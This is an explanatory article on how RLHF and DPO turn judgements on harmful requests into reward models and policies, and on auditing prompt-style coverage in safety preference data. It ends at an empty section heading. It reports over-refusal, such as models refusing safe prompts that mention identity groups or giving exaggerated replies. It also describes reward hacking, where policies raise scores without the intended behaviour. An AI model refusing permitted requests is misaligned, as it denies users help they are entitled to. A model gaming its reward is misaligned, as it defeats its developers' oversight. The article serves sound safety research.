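# Unsafe prompt styles in preference data, and how policy optimisation exploits the gaps

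## How judgements on harmful requests become a reward and then a policy

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt a judge thought better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to change how a model behaves after it has learned to write. The model learns to write by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, which does little to teach it to distinguish a request for help with fraud from a request for a recipe. Developers then usually train the model to imitate answers that people wrote, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, they use judgements on pairs of answers to shape the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that imitation is not enough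 because safety and tone are hard to pin down in a single correct answer, and because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

A harmful request has content (what it asks for) and a prompt style (how the user asks for it). The user might ask a question or give an order, write in English or Swahili, ask plainly or inside a story, and use one message or ten. Preference data contain a limited range of styles. Whether a model stays safe outside that range depends on the steps that lead from a judge's choice to the finished model, which are few enough to trace with a single request.

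### One request, two responses, one judgement

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) from an early assistant at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A worker pursues a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, and writes the request in whatever words come to mind. The worker then sees two responses and picks the more harmful one, and the conversation continues from there. The choice is reversed for training, so the response the worker passed over becomes the preferred one.

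The result is a preference pair: one prompt with two responses, one of them marked as preferred. The mark leaves out how strong the preference was. Anthropic's workers recorded this, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, so a choice between a robbery plan and a refusal can count as much as a choice between two refusals. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, "preferred" also means only better than the other response shown. Both responses may be harmful. Judges also differ, with Anthropic's own researchers agreeing with the workers only about 63% of the time.

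Judges do not always prefer the safer response, and training passes their preferences on to the reward and then the policy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user when judging training data, even for potentially harmful requests. They prioritised harmlessness and truthfulness only in the final evaluation. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on votes cast in 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers compare answers from different models. The model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3, and the researchers suspect that this was because the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers.

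Many projects now have an AI model choose between the two responses, and according to Lambert the exact mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown. The later steps work the same way whether the judge is a person or an AI model.

### Fitting a reward model

A reward model extends the pairs into a function that can score any response to any prompt. Developers usually build it from a language model by removing the final layer, which outputs words, and attaching one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. They also need a rule linking scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

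P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

If the preferred response to the robbery request is a refusal and the rejected one is a plan, the difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, the refusal's score minus the plan's. At a gap of 0, the refusal has a 50% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.69. At a gap of 2, the chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13, while at −2 the chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the reward model most on pairs that it ranks wrongly.

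This loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every response to the robbery request would leave the loss unchanged, so comparing a score of 3 on one prompt with a 5 on another doesn't show which answer is safer. Liu and colleagues show a related limit using a simplified reward model, in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. The pairs determine the weights only along directions in which preferred and rejected responses differ. Suppose some features matter only when a harmful request takes the form of a film script, and no pair contains such a request. The data then don't determine the weights on those features, but the reward model still scores responses to such requests.

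### Training the policy on the score

The policy is the language model that developers now train to obtain high scores. Rewarding the score alone would invite it to drift towards any text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model, π₀, which is normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. Policy optimisation looks for the policy π that maximises, on average over the training prompts,

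expected r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence: draw responses from the new policy, take the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under π₀, and average. The coefficient β sets the price of such changes. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work and put to new use:

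π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each response's old probability is multiplied by the exponential of its score over β, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Writing π* for the right-hand side, the objective for any single prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). Since β log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, the objective is highest at π*.

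Policy optimisation multiplies the odds of the safe response over the harmful one by exp(reward gap / β), where the reward gap is the safe response's reward minus the harmful one's. Training therefore makes the model safer than it was when the gap is positive and more dangerous when it is negative, and a small β magnifies either effect.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model because it sums over every possible response. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method in early RLHF, instead approaches the optimum by trial and error. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts β times the log-ratio of new to old probability from each score. It then raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers the rest, limiting how far each update can go. The strength of this KL penalty varies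 widely between projects. The InstructGPT team added one at every token to limit exploitation of the reward model, whereas Bai and colleagues set theirs at 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, dispenses with the separate reward model. It turns the exact solution around, so that the score becomes β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term in Z(x) that is the same for every response to a prompt. In a pair, that shared term cancels. Substituting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

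loss = −log σ( β log[ π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ] − β log[ π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ] )

Training on this raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, each measured against the starting model. The policy generates no responses during training, so the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair change only as a side effect. The ratio of the policy's probabilities to the starting model's acts as an implicit reward, which can still be wrong. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that this implicit reward ranked pairs less accurately than a separately fitted reward model, both on summaries of unfamiliar kinds of text and on responses from unfamiliar models.

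### Preference prompts, training prompts and user prompts

The formulas above use one symbol, x, for prompts from three sources. Preference prompts are those for which somebody judged a pair of answers. Policy training prompts are those the policy answers during PPO, when no human judges the answers. User prompts are those people type once the model is in service. DPO trains only on the judged pairs, so its preference prompts are also its policy training prompts.

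The prompts used to train the reward model and the policy can differ considerably, even within one project. InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the labellers, while PPO used about 31,000, all from customers. Those customers were trying out models on OpenAI's test page; the team left out data from businesses running the models in products. More than 96% of the whole collection was in English. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained the policy on 137,000 prompts from their preference data and another 369,000 that a language model wrote after seeing about ten human examples at a time. This method produces many prompts with little human effort, but it seems better suited to producing more of the styles in the examples than to finding new ones.

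If a style occurs in the policy training prompts but not in the preference prompts, the reward model scores responses to it without having learned from any judgements on that style, and policy optimisation acts on those scores. Ivison and colleagues saw something like this in mathematics. When they used a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a general collection of preference pairs, the policy did worse on grade-school problems after training on mathematical prompts than after training on prompts from the original collection. They think the reward model may have generalised poorly to unfamiliar prompts. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same pairs, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% when the new prompts came from the test's own training set. Safety could behave differently from arithmetic, but there too the reward model would be scoring responses to kinds of prompt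 it never saw judged.

If a style occurs only among user prompts, the model is never trained on a bad reward for it. Its behaviour on that style depends on how well its training on other styles generalises, and nothing in the training run would reveal a failure.

### Prompt coverage and response coverage

Prompt coverage is how well the prompts in the preference data represent those the policy will receive during optimisation and in use. Response coverage is how well the compared responses represent the ones the trained policy will give to the same prompts. A dataset can have good prompt coverage and poor response coverage, or the reverse.

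A preference dataset can cover prompts well but responses poorly. For example, it might contain fraud requests in a dozen languages, phrased as questions, orders and stories, but pair every request with only a one-line refusal and blunt compliance. The reward model then has no training examples of answers that open with a warning and then comply, and a policy in training may well start to write such answers. Another dataset might have good response coverage, including partial help, warnings followed by compliance, refusals with reasons and offers of a lawful alternative, but contain only direct English questions. A fraud request in Swahili would fall outside that data.

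In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. They took a small reward model trained to rank English summaries, then translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompt | Responses | Pairs ranked correctly |
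|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Unfamiliar responses lowered the reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. But the tests used summaries, so they are weak evidence that prompt style matters little for safety. A reader can often tell which of two summaries is better without studying the original, and in further tests even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. With a harmful request, the right response depends on the prompt. A reward model that gives the prompt little weight could therefore do tolerably well on summaries and badly on harmful requests.

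Theorists have paid more attention to responses than to prompts. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) is a typical example. It draws all prompts from one fixed distribution, which takes prompt coverage for granted, but adds an explicit assumption about response coverage because the compared responses don't come from the policy under study. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) considers the case where prompts are too few or too similar. It is then mathematically impossible to recover the true reward in full, though the unrecoverable part shrinks as the prompts become more diverse.

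To maintain response coverage, practitioners collect judgements on the output of the model they are training, or a closely related one, and collect more as the model changes. Bai and colleagues did this roughly weekly, but only for helpfulness; their refreshed data contained no red-teaming comparisons. Ordinary tests may not reveal a mismatch between a reward model and the policy it is meant to train. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested some reward models that were built on a different base model from the policy's, or trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in policy training. These reward models scored well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several answers, but lagged when used to train a policy with PPO.

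### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score from the reward model without showing the behaviour that the score was meant to measure. It requires no intent, because policy optimisation searches for high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As Liu and colleagues argue, high average accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that reward hacking won't occur, since the search concentrates on responses that may have been rare or absent in the data.

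Overoptimisation is the stage at which further training raises the score while true quality falls. Some reward hacking can occur well before that, as long as real improvement outweighs it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic demonstration. It used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As optimisation against a smaller model continued, the large model's score rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form also fits results from DPO and related methods.

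More judgements postpone the turning point, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on true improvement that grows roughly as √min(K, log pM), where K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is a stylised measure of how much comparisons on one prompt inform another. In the paper's experiments, M ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on a thousand, and the best true score on new prompts closely followed √log M, which grows by only about 40% over that range. The theory uses a single p for all prompts. But if requests in an unfamiliar style share little with the data, their effective p is low, and the data justify less movement away from the starting model on those requests than on familiar ones.

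Overoptimisation on harmful requests can also make a policy too cautious. Some of Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the way they had collected judgements. Workers had always chosen the more harmful response, so beyond the first turn the pairs contained little evidence of what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like. A flat refusal was therefore an easy way to score well.

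## Counting the unsafe prompt styles in a preference dataset

To measure prompt coverage, an auditor chooses which properties of prompts to record, labels every prompt, and counts the preference pairs that have each combination of properties. Each combination, such as fraud requests in Swahili phrased as instructions, is called a cell. The auditor then compares the counts with the prompts the model will receive.

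### Choosing the properties

Most audits start with harm category, but datasets categorise harm differently. Some have one broad class for illegal activities, while others separate theft from drug use. To build *SORRY-Bench*, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) merged the categories of ten earlier datasets. They had GPT-4 sort 3,656 existing prompts into the merged categories, with an "Others" class for anything that did not fit. Four of the researchers read the prompts in "Others", revised the categories and repeated the process until they agreed no more changes were needed, ending with 44 categories. The ten datasets together had nearly three times as many prompts about fraud, sexually explicit content or social stereotypes as about self-harm.

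The categories to count depend on the developer and the place. The 44 include legal and medical advice, which some developers allow and others restrict. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a Hausa version of PKU-SafeRLHF, a large English safety dataset from Peking University. Its makers dropped four of the original 19 categories, including copyright and privacy violations, because they considered them foreign to the Hausa context or not prominent in it.

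SORRY-Bench provides a ready-made list of prompt styles. Xie and colleagues collected 440 requests, ten per category, and phrased each as an instruction. They then rewrote each request in 20 ways, which gave 8,800 more prompts.

| Property changed | Versions | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Question, slang, uncommon dialect, technical terms, role play, misspellings | GPT-4 paraphrase |
| Persuasion | Logical appeal, authority endorsement, expert endorsement, evidence-based persuasion, misrepresentation | GPT-4 paraphrase |
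| Encoding | ASCII codes, Morse code, Caesar cipher, Atbash cipher | Mechanical conversion |
| Language | Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, Simplified Chinese, French | Google Translate |

Because every rewrite starts from the same 440 requests, a tester can change the style while holding the content nearly constant. The researchers found that the rewrites notably changed how often models refused. An auditor can use the same list of styles to label an existing dataset, but it needs additions. Each rewrite changes only one property, so the list has no combinations such as Tamil slang or French role play. It also lacks conversations of several turns and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These harmless requests belong in the count because, if a word appears only in harmful requests, a reward model may learn to favour refusal whenever that word appears. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test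 for South Asian languages, includes them as controls, which make up 125 of its 500 prompts in each of 12 languages.

### Labelling prompts and responses

A short program can count turns, measure length and detect Morse code, but labelling role play, persuasion and harm takes judgement, so an auditor needs people or a language model for those. The auditor should remove near-copies before counting, because a hundred versions of one request add less to a dataset than a hundred different requests. Xie and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of distinct words that two prompts share by the number that appear in either. Across their 440 prompts, overlap with the closest earlier prompt averaged 44.5%. This measure works within one language but misses translations of the same request.

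Prompts and responses need separate labels, because a harmful request may receive a harmless answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that, across 1,050 prompt–response pairs, the prompt's harm label matched an AI judge's label for the whole exchange only 62.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators judging whole exchanges agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66, so disagreement between labellers explains only a small part of the mismatch. Counting harmful prompts therefore doesn't show how many pairs contain a harmful response, or whether the preferred response is the safe one.

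### What Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data contain

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed audit of a safety preference dataset. It covers the Helpful and Harmless data, which Anthropic published alongside the work of Bai and colleagues, and counts more than 200 models trained on that data. The training portion holds 160,800 pairs. About 73% come from conversations in which crowdworkers asked for help or advice, and the rest come from red-teaming. Anthropic gave the red-teaming workers no definition of harm because it hoped for more varied attempts. Prompts average 2.3 turns of dialogue.

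To see what the workers tried, Chehbouni and colleagues converted each red-teaming prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped nearby points with the K-means algorithm, and named the ten resulting clusters. Four concern crime (drugs, violence, theft and a mixed group of other illegal acts). Two concern abusive speech, one covering racism and the other swearing and insults. Three more cover sex, invasions of privacy, and pranks that could hurt someone. The tenth, labelled irrelevant, holds prompts unlikely to lead any model to say something harmful, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. The prompts also vary widely in severity, since one worker chose alphabet soup as the topic of a harmful conversation and another chose violent crime. The data carry no severity label, so training gives these pairs equal weight.

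The clusters describe topics and don't count prompt styles. The paper prints three example prompts for each cluster, 30 in all, of which 24 are questions, five are statements and one is an order. These examples were picked to illustrate topics, so they can't establish proportions. Still, they suggest that people tend to ask questions when they choose their own wording, whereas SORRY-Bench's base requests are all instructions. A dataset built in either way would contain few prompts in the other form.

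#### Identity terms

The audit also counted how often 50 identity terms, words for groups of people, appeared in each portion. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless portion, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful portion. A model trained on both portions could learn to treat "Muslim" and "Jewish" as signs of a harmful request.

Chehbouni and colleagues tested this by training three small language models with DPO on three versions of the data: the helpful portion alone, the full dataset, and a filtered dataset that excluded prompts containing any of the 50 terms. The filter removed only about 4% of the pairs. They then measured refusals on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts.

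| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
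| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

These results alone are weak evidence that identity terms caused the over-refusal. Filtering also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three models, so it may have made them less likely to refuse any prompt. Pythia also refused slightly more safe prompts after filtering. A second test isolates the terms better by inserting each of the 50 terms in turn into 25 safe prompts about social groups. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term.

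The refusal rates are rough, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Xie and colleagues tested a similar keyword method on their own benchmark and found low agreement with human judgements (a kappa of 0.37). The phrase search would also count an apology for not understanding the question as a refusal, and the models trained on the full data often apologised for this reason.

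#### The preferred responses

The habit of apologising probably came from the preferred responses. Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations from the harmless portion to develop a set of labels, then applied them by hand to a random 10% of its 42,000 preferred conversations. They accepted the workers' ideas of harm and looked only at what the assistant had done.

| Label | What the preferred response does | Share |
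|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and offers advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to perform: nonsense, repetition, confusion or a request for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority group | 43.7% |

In more than 40% of these pairs, the worker chose the less harmful of two harmful responses. A reward model can correctly learn from such data that a confused answer is better than a harmful one, but the data contain few examples of a clear, reasoned refusal.

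The share of conversations with each label is fairly reliable, though individual labels are less so. Each conversation received one label, and when the researchers had 400 labelled a second time, the kappa was only 0.50. The totals were similar: 184 and 183 unhelpful, 162 and 170 harmful, 54 and 60 acceptable. Some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of assigning the three-way label. Xie and colleagues asked only whether a response gave substantial help with an unsafe request, and their six annotators reached an average kappa of about 0.9.

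BeaverTails, a later dataset that drew on Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, has the same problem. Its annotators marked 45% of the preferred responses as harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues ran their own classifier on the rest and labelled 19% of those unhelpful.

### Prompts written by models, and general preference data

A developer who wants even coverage of harm categories can have a language model write the prompts. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had models write 77.6% of their 44,600 prompts. A model they had fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3 wrote 63.6% of the total, and an "uncensored" model with little safety training wrote another 14.0%. For each harm category, the team gave the prompt-writing model safety guidelines and many example prompts, and asked for three new prompts of rising severity. The Llama 3 model then added context to the prompts to make them longer and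 more varied.

Three smaller Llama-based models answered each prompt once at default settings and ten more times at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random. The researchers kept good answers that differed from one another. People and AI models together labelled 265,000 prompt–response pairs for harm category and severity. The team also collected 166,800 preference comparisons, some with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

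This recipe controls harm category and severity but not style, which depends on the example prompts and on the models that wrote the other prompts. More prompts from the same recipe would add to the existing categories, but not necessarily add a new language or framing. The categories also overlap. Labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, so the 19 categories offer somewhat less variety than 19 distinct ones would.

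Developers often also train on general preference data, which contain far fewer unsafe prompts. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used language models to label five widely used open datasets for DPO. A safety classifier rated 95–98% of the prompts in each dataset as safe. Four of the datasets were 96–99% English, and the fifth, TuluDPO, was about 12% non-English, mainly French and German.

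With 272,898 pairs, TuluDPO is the largest of the five. If 2–5% of its prompts are unsafe, it has between 5,500 and 13,600 unsafe prompts. About 1.5% of its prompts involve role play. If language, role play and safety were independent, only 10 to 25 unsafe prompts would be both non-English and role play, and they would have to cover every non-English language and harm category.

Djuhera and colleagues add that language and safety labels are not significantly correlated with performance after training, and they ignore both when assembling a better mixture from the five datasets. They measure performance on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and coding, none of which tests whether a model refuses a harmful request. They support the claim about correlation by citing their earlier study of supervised fine-tuning data. The finding is a reasonable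 guide for building a better general assistant, but it doesn't show whether safety coverage affects safety.

Selecting data for general performance could even reduce the share of rare styles. The new mixture keeps mostly prompts that an AI judge rated "good" or "excellent" for clarity and structure, and slang and misspelt requests may often fall short of that standard. Role play makes up 1.1% of the new mixture, compared with 1.5% of TuluDPO, the mixture's main source.

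### Cross-tabulating 42,000 pairs

None of these studies counts harm category, language and grammatical form together, so the following example is invented. Sorting 42,000 pairs, about as many as Anthropic's harmless portion contains, by five forms, ten languages and ten harm categories would give 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 cells, with 84 pairs in each if they were spread evenly.

Suppose English accounts for 96% of the pairs and nine other languages share the remaining 4% equally. Questions make up 70%, instructions 20%, statements 7%, role play 2% and encoded text 1%. The ten harm categories make up 25, 20, 15, 12, 9, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 2%. If the three properties are independent, the expected count in a cell is 42,000 multiplied by the three shares.

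| Language | Form | Harm category | Expected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Question | Most common | 7,056 |
| English | Role play | Most common | 202 |
| English | Role play | One of the rarest | 16 |
| One other language | Question | Most common | 33 |
| One other language | Question | One of the rarest | 2.6 |
| One other language | Role play | Most common | 0.9 |
| One other language | Role play | One of the rarest | 0.07 |

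Only 33 of the 500 cells reach 84 pairs. All 33 are in English, and together they hold 94% of the data. Another 243 cells have an expected count below one. These gaps aren't visible in the totals for single properties, where 840 role-play pairs and 1,680 non-English pairs both seem like a reasonable start.

Real properties are rarely independent, so the auditor has to count the pairs in each cell directly. If one group of workers wrote all the role play and wrote it in English, every non-English role-play cell would be empty, whatever the result of the multiplication. Adding properties also spreads the same data over more cells. Splitting each cell into single-turn and multi-turn conversations would give 1,000 cells with an average of 42 pairs each.

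Even a cell with 84 pairs may contain few acceptable preferred responses. If its preferred responses were like those in Anthropic's harmless portion, about 10 would be acceptable, 37 unhelpful and 37 harmful. The table should therefore record both the total number of pairs in each cell and the number whose preferred response is acceptable.

### Label errors in rare cells

Automatic labels are least reliable for rare classes, which are where an audit most needs them. Suppose 0.1% of items belong to some class, and a labeller finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of all other items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows that about half of the labeller's detections are then false and the measured share is 90% too high. The same error rate would barely change the count of a common class, such as English questions.

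If the auditor knows the labeller's error rates, a standard formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects the total. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

true share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share that the labeller flags, q₁ is the probability that it flags a prompt that belongs to the class, and q₀ is the probability that it passes over one that doesn't. Suppose a labeller marks 3% of the 42,000 prompts as role play, with q₁ = 0.80 and q₀ = 0.98. The true share is then 0.01 / 0.78, or 1.3%. It flagged 1,260 prompts, of which only about 430 are role play, and it missed another 110 or so. The formula repairs the total without showing which flags are wrong, so somebody still has to read the flagged prompts before assigning them to cells.

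The error rates must be measured on the same dataset as the share being estimated. In tests by Ji and colleagues on PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 87% of unsafe prompt–response pairs and wrongly flagged 10.7% of safe ones. If the same classifier flagged 3% of a general dataset, entering the PKU-SafeRLHF error rates into the formula would give an impossible unsafe share of about −10%. The classifier must wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary requests than of safe answers to provocative ones.

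Missed cases can distort an audit just as badly. On the same data, OpenAI's Moderation API caught 5% of the unsafe pairs, and Google's Perspective API, which scores toxic language, caught 11%. An auditor who relied on either tool would wrongly conclude that a dataset built around harm contained very little of it. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a classifier on their hand labels to cover the rest of the harmless portion. It was right on 81% of harmful responses and 79% of unhelpful ones, but on only 52% of those labelled acceptable, the label that matters most.

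To measure error rates, the auditor hand-labels a sample. A simple random sample of 400 prompts would contain about four examples of a style that makes up 1% of the dataset, too few to estimate how many the labeller misses. It is better to oversample prompts that seem likely to belong to rare styles, then weight each sampled prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection so that the estimates still describe the whole dataset.

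### Comparing the counts with use

An auditor can compare the finished table with two other sets of prompts. The first is the set used in policy optimisation, which the developer already has and can label in the same way. Here the auditor looks for cells with many policy training prompts but few judged pairs. The second is the set of prompts users send, which the developer can know only from logs of past use.

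Such logs look quite unlike a balanced test. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, combined prompts from SORRY-Bench with harmful ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers drew 60 of the real prompts to preserve natural patterns of use. Of these, 44 concerned hate, sexual content or child sexual exploitation, even though the researchers had capped the number from each category. None concerned weapons of mass destruction, elections or non-violent crime.

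Some of the most dangerous requests are rare in usage logs, so a dataset that matched the logs would have almost no pairs for them. Logs also reflect the languages and phrasings that earlier models handled well, so a style can be rare because it didn't work on those models. A developer might reasonably use logs to decide how many pairs to collect for common requests, and set a minimum for rare ones based on how severe the harm could be.

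## What a reward model learns from a narrow range of unsafe prompts

A reward model also scores responses in the empty cells of a coverage table, using whatever it learned from the cells that contain pairs. It may have learned little more than to give high scores to a habit of wording, such as an apology, that usually accompanied safe answers. Two faults in the data can cause this. One is a narrow range of prompts, which leaves out requests where the wording would be a poor guide to the better response. The other is biased responses, where the wording predicts the label during training because the preferred answers share it or because the labels themselves are wrong. Many datasets have both faults, but the remedies differ, so it matters which one an experiment tested.

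### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x doesn't change the loss. The ten points added to every response to the robbery request are an example. No amount of preference data can therefore determine c(x). The offset itself does little harm, because it doesn't change the probabilities in the exact solution for the policy. It multiplies both the weight of every response and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β).

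Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which is "the request is harmful". That feature has the same value for both responses in a pair, so it cancels, and training gives it no weight. Harmfulness can affect the difference in reward only through a combined feature, such as "the request is harmful and the response refuses". If every prompt in the data is harmful, this combined feature always has the same value as "the response refuses". The data then fit a preference for refusing harmful requests and a preference for refusing all requests equally well, and only harmless prompts can distinguish the two.

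Training has no built-in preference for the right feature. For a single pair, one step of gradient descent changes each weight by

change = η · (1 − p) · d

where η is the step size, p is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the recorded choice, and d is the feature's value in the preferred response minus its value in the rejected one. Nothing in this rule refers to harm. An apology or a short answer gains weight in the same way as harmlessness does, provided it is more common among preferred responses. The weights also keep growing after the model ranks every pair correctly, because p never quite reaches 1.

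Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, describe the same process by splitting a reward into a part that all preference datasets share and a "drift" specific to one dataset. The loss depends only on the sum of the two, so training enlarges the drift along with the shared part. They trained five reward models from the same 1.4-billion-parameter language model, each on a different dataset, and compared their scores on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. The four models trained on helpfulness, summaries, general chat and answers based on web searches shifted the score differences in a different direction from the model trained on harmlessness data.

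### A toy reward with two features

Two features are enough to show how a shortcut survives training. Let one feature be 1 if the response is not harmful, with weight a, and let the other be 1 if the response contains refusal wording, such as an apology followed by "I can't help with that", with weight b. The reward is

r = a · (not harmful) + b · (refusal wording)

Every training pair compares a plain refusal, which has both features, with a harmful plan, which has neither. The reward gap is a + b, and the loss depends only on this sum. All four rows below have a training gap of 4, so they all have a loss of 0.018.

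| a | b | Training pair: refusal minus plan | Film script: safe scene minus apology followed by plan | Harmless request: answer minus refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |

The fourth column covers a new prompt style, in which a user asks for a film scene about a robbery. One response writes the scene without any usable method, while the other apologises and then supplies the method. Only the harmful response contains refusal wording, so the gap between the safe response and the harmful one is a − b. The last column covers an ordinary request that deserves an answer, where the gap between answering and refusing is −b. Only the first row ranks all three comparisons correctly, but no training pair is evidence for it over the others.

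The starting weights and the prominence of each feature determine which row training reaches. If both weights start at zero, the update rule changes them equally and both end at 2. But if refusal wording is easier to detect, so that its feature has a value of 3 where the harmlessness feature has a value of 1, its weight grows three times as fast. That weight also multiplies a value three times as large, so refusal wording supplies nine-tenths of the training gap, or 3.6 of the 4 points. On the film script, the gap becomes 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2, and the reward model predicts that judges will prefer the response with the apology and the robbery method 96% of the time. Refusal wording is plausibly easier to detect because apologies look much alike, whereas judging harm requires working out what a response would enable someone to do.

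Pairs from the new style make it possible to estimate a and b separately. Suppose judges choose the refusal over the plan 90% of the time, and the safe scene over the apology followed by a plan 75% of the time. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these rates, so a + b = ln 9 = 2.20 and a − b = ln 3 = 1.10. The only solution is a = 1.65 and b = 0.55. More pairs of the original kind would have made the estimate of a + b more precise, but could not have separated a from b.

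A real reward model starts from a language model that already represents a good deal about harm, so it won't necessarily learn the shortcut. The toy example shows that the shortcut is consistent with the data, but it takes experiments to show whether a real reward model learns it.

### Training on only one kind of request

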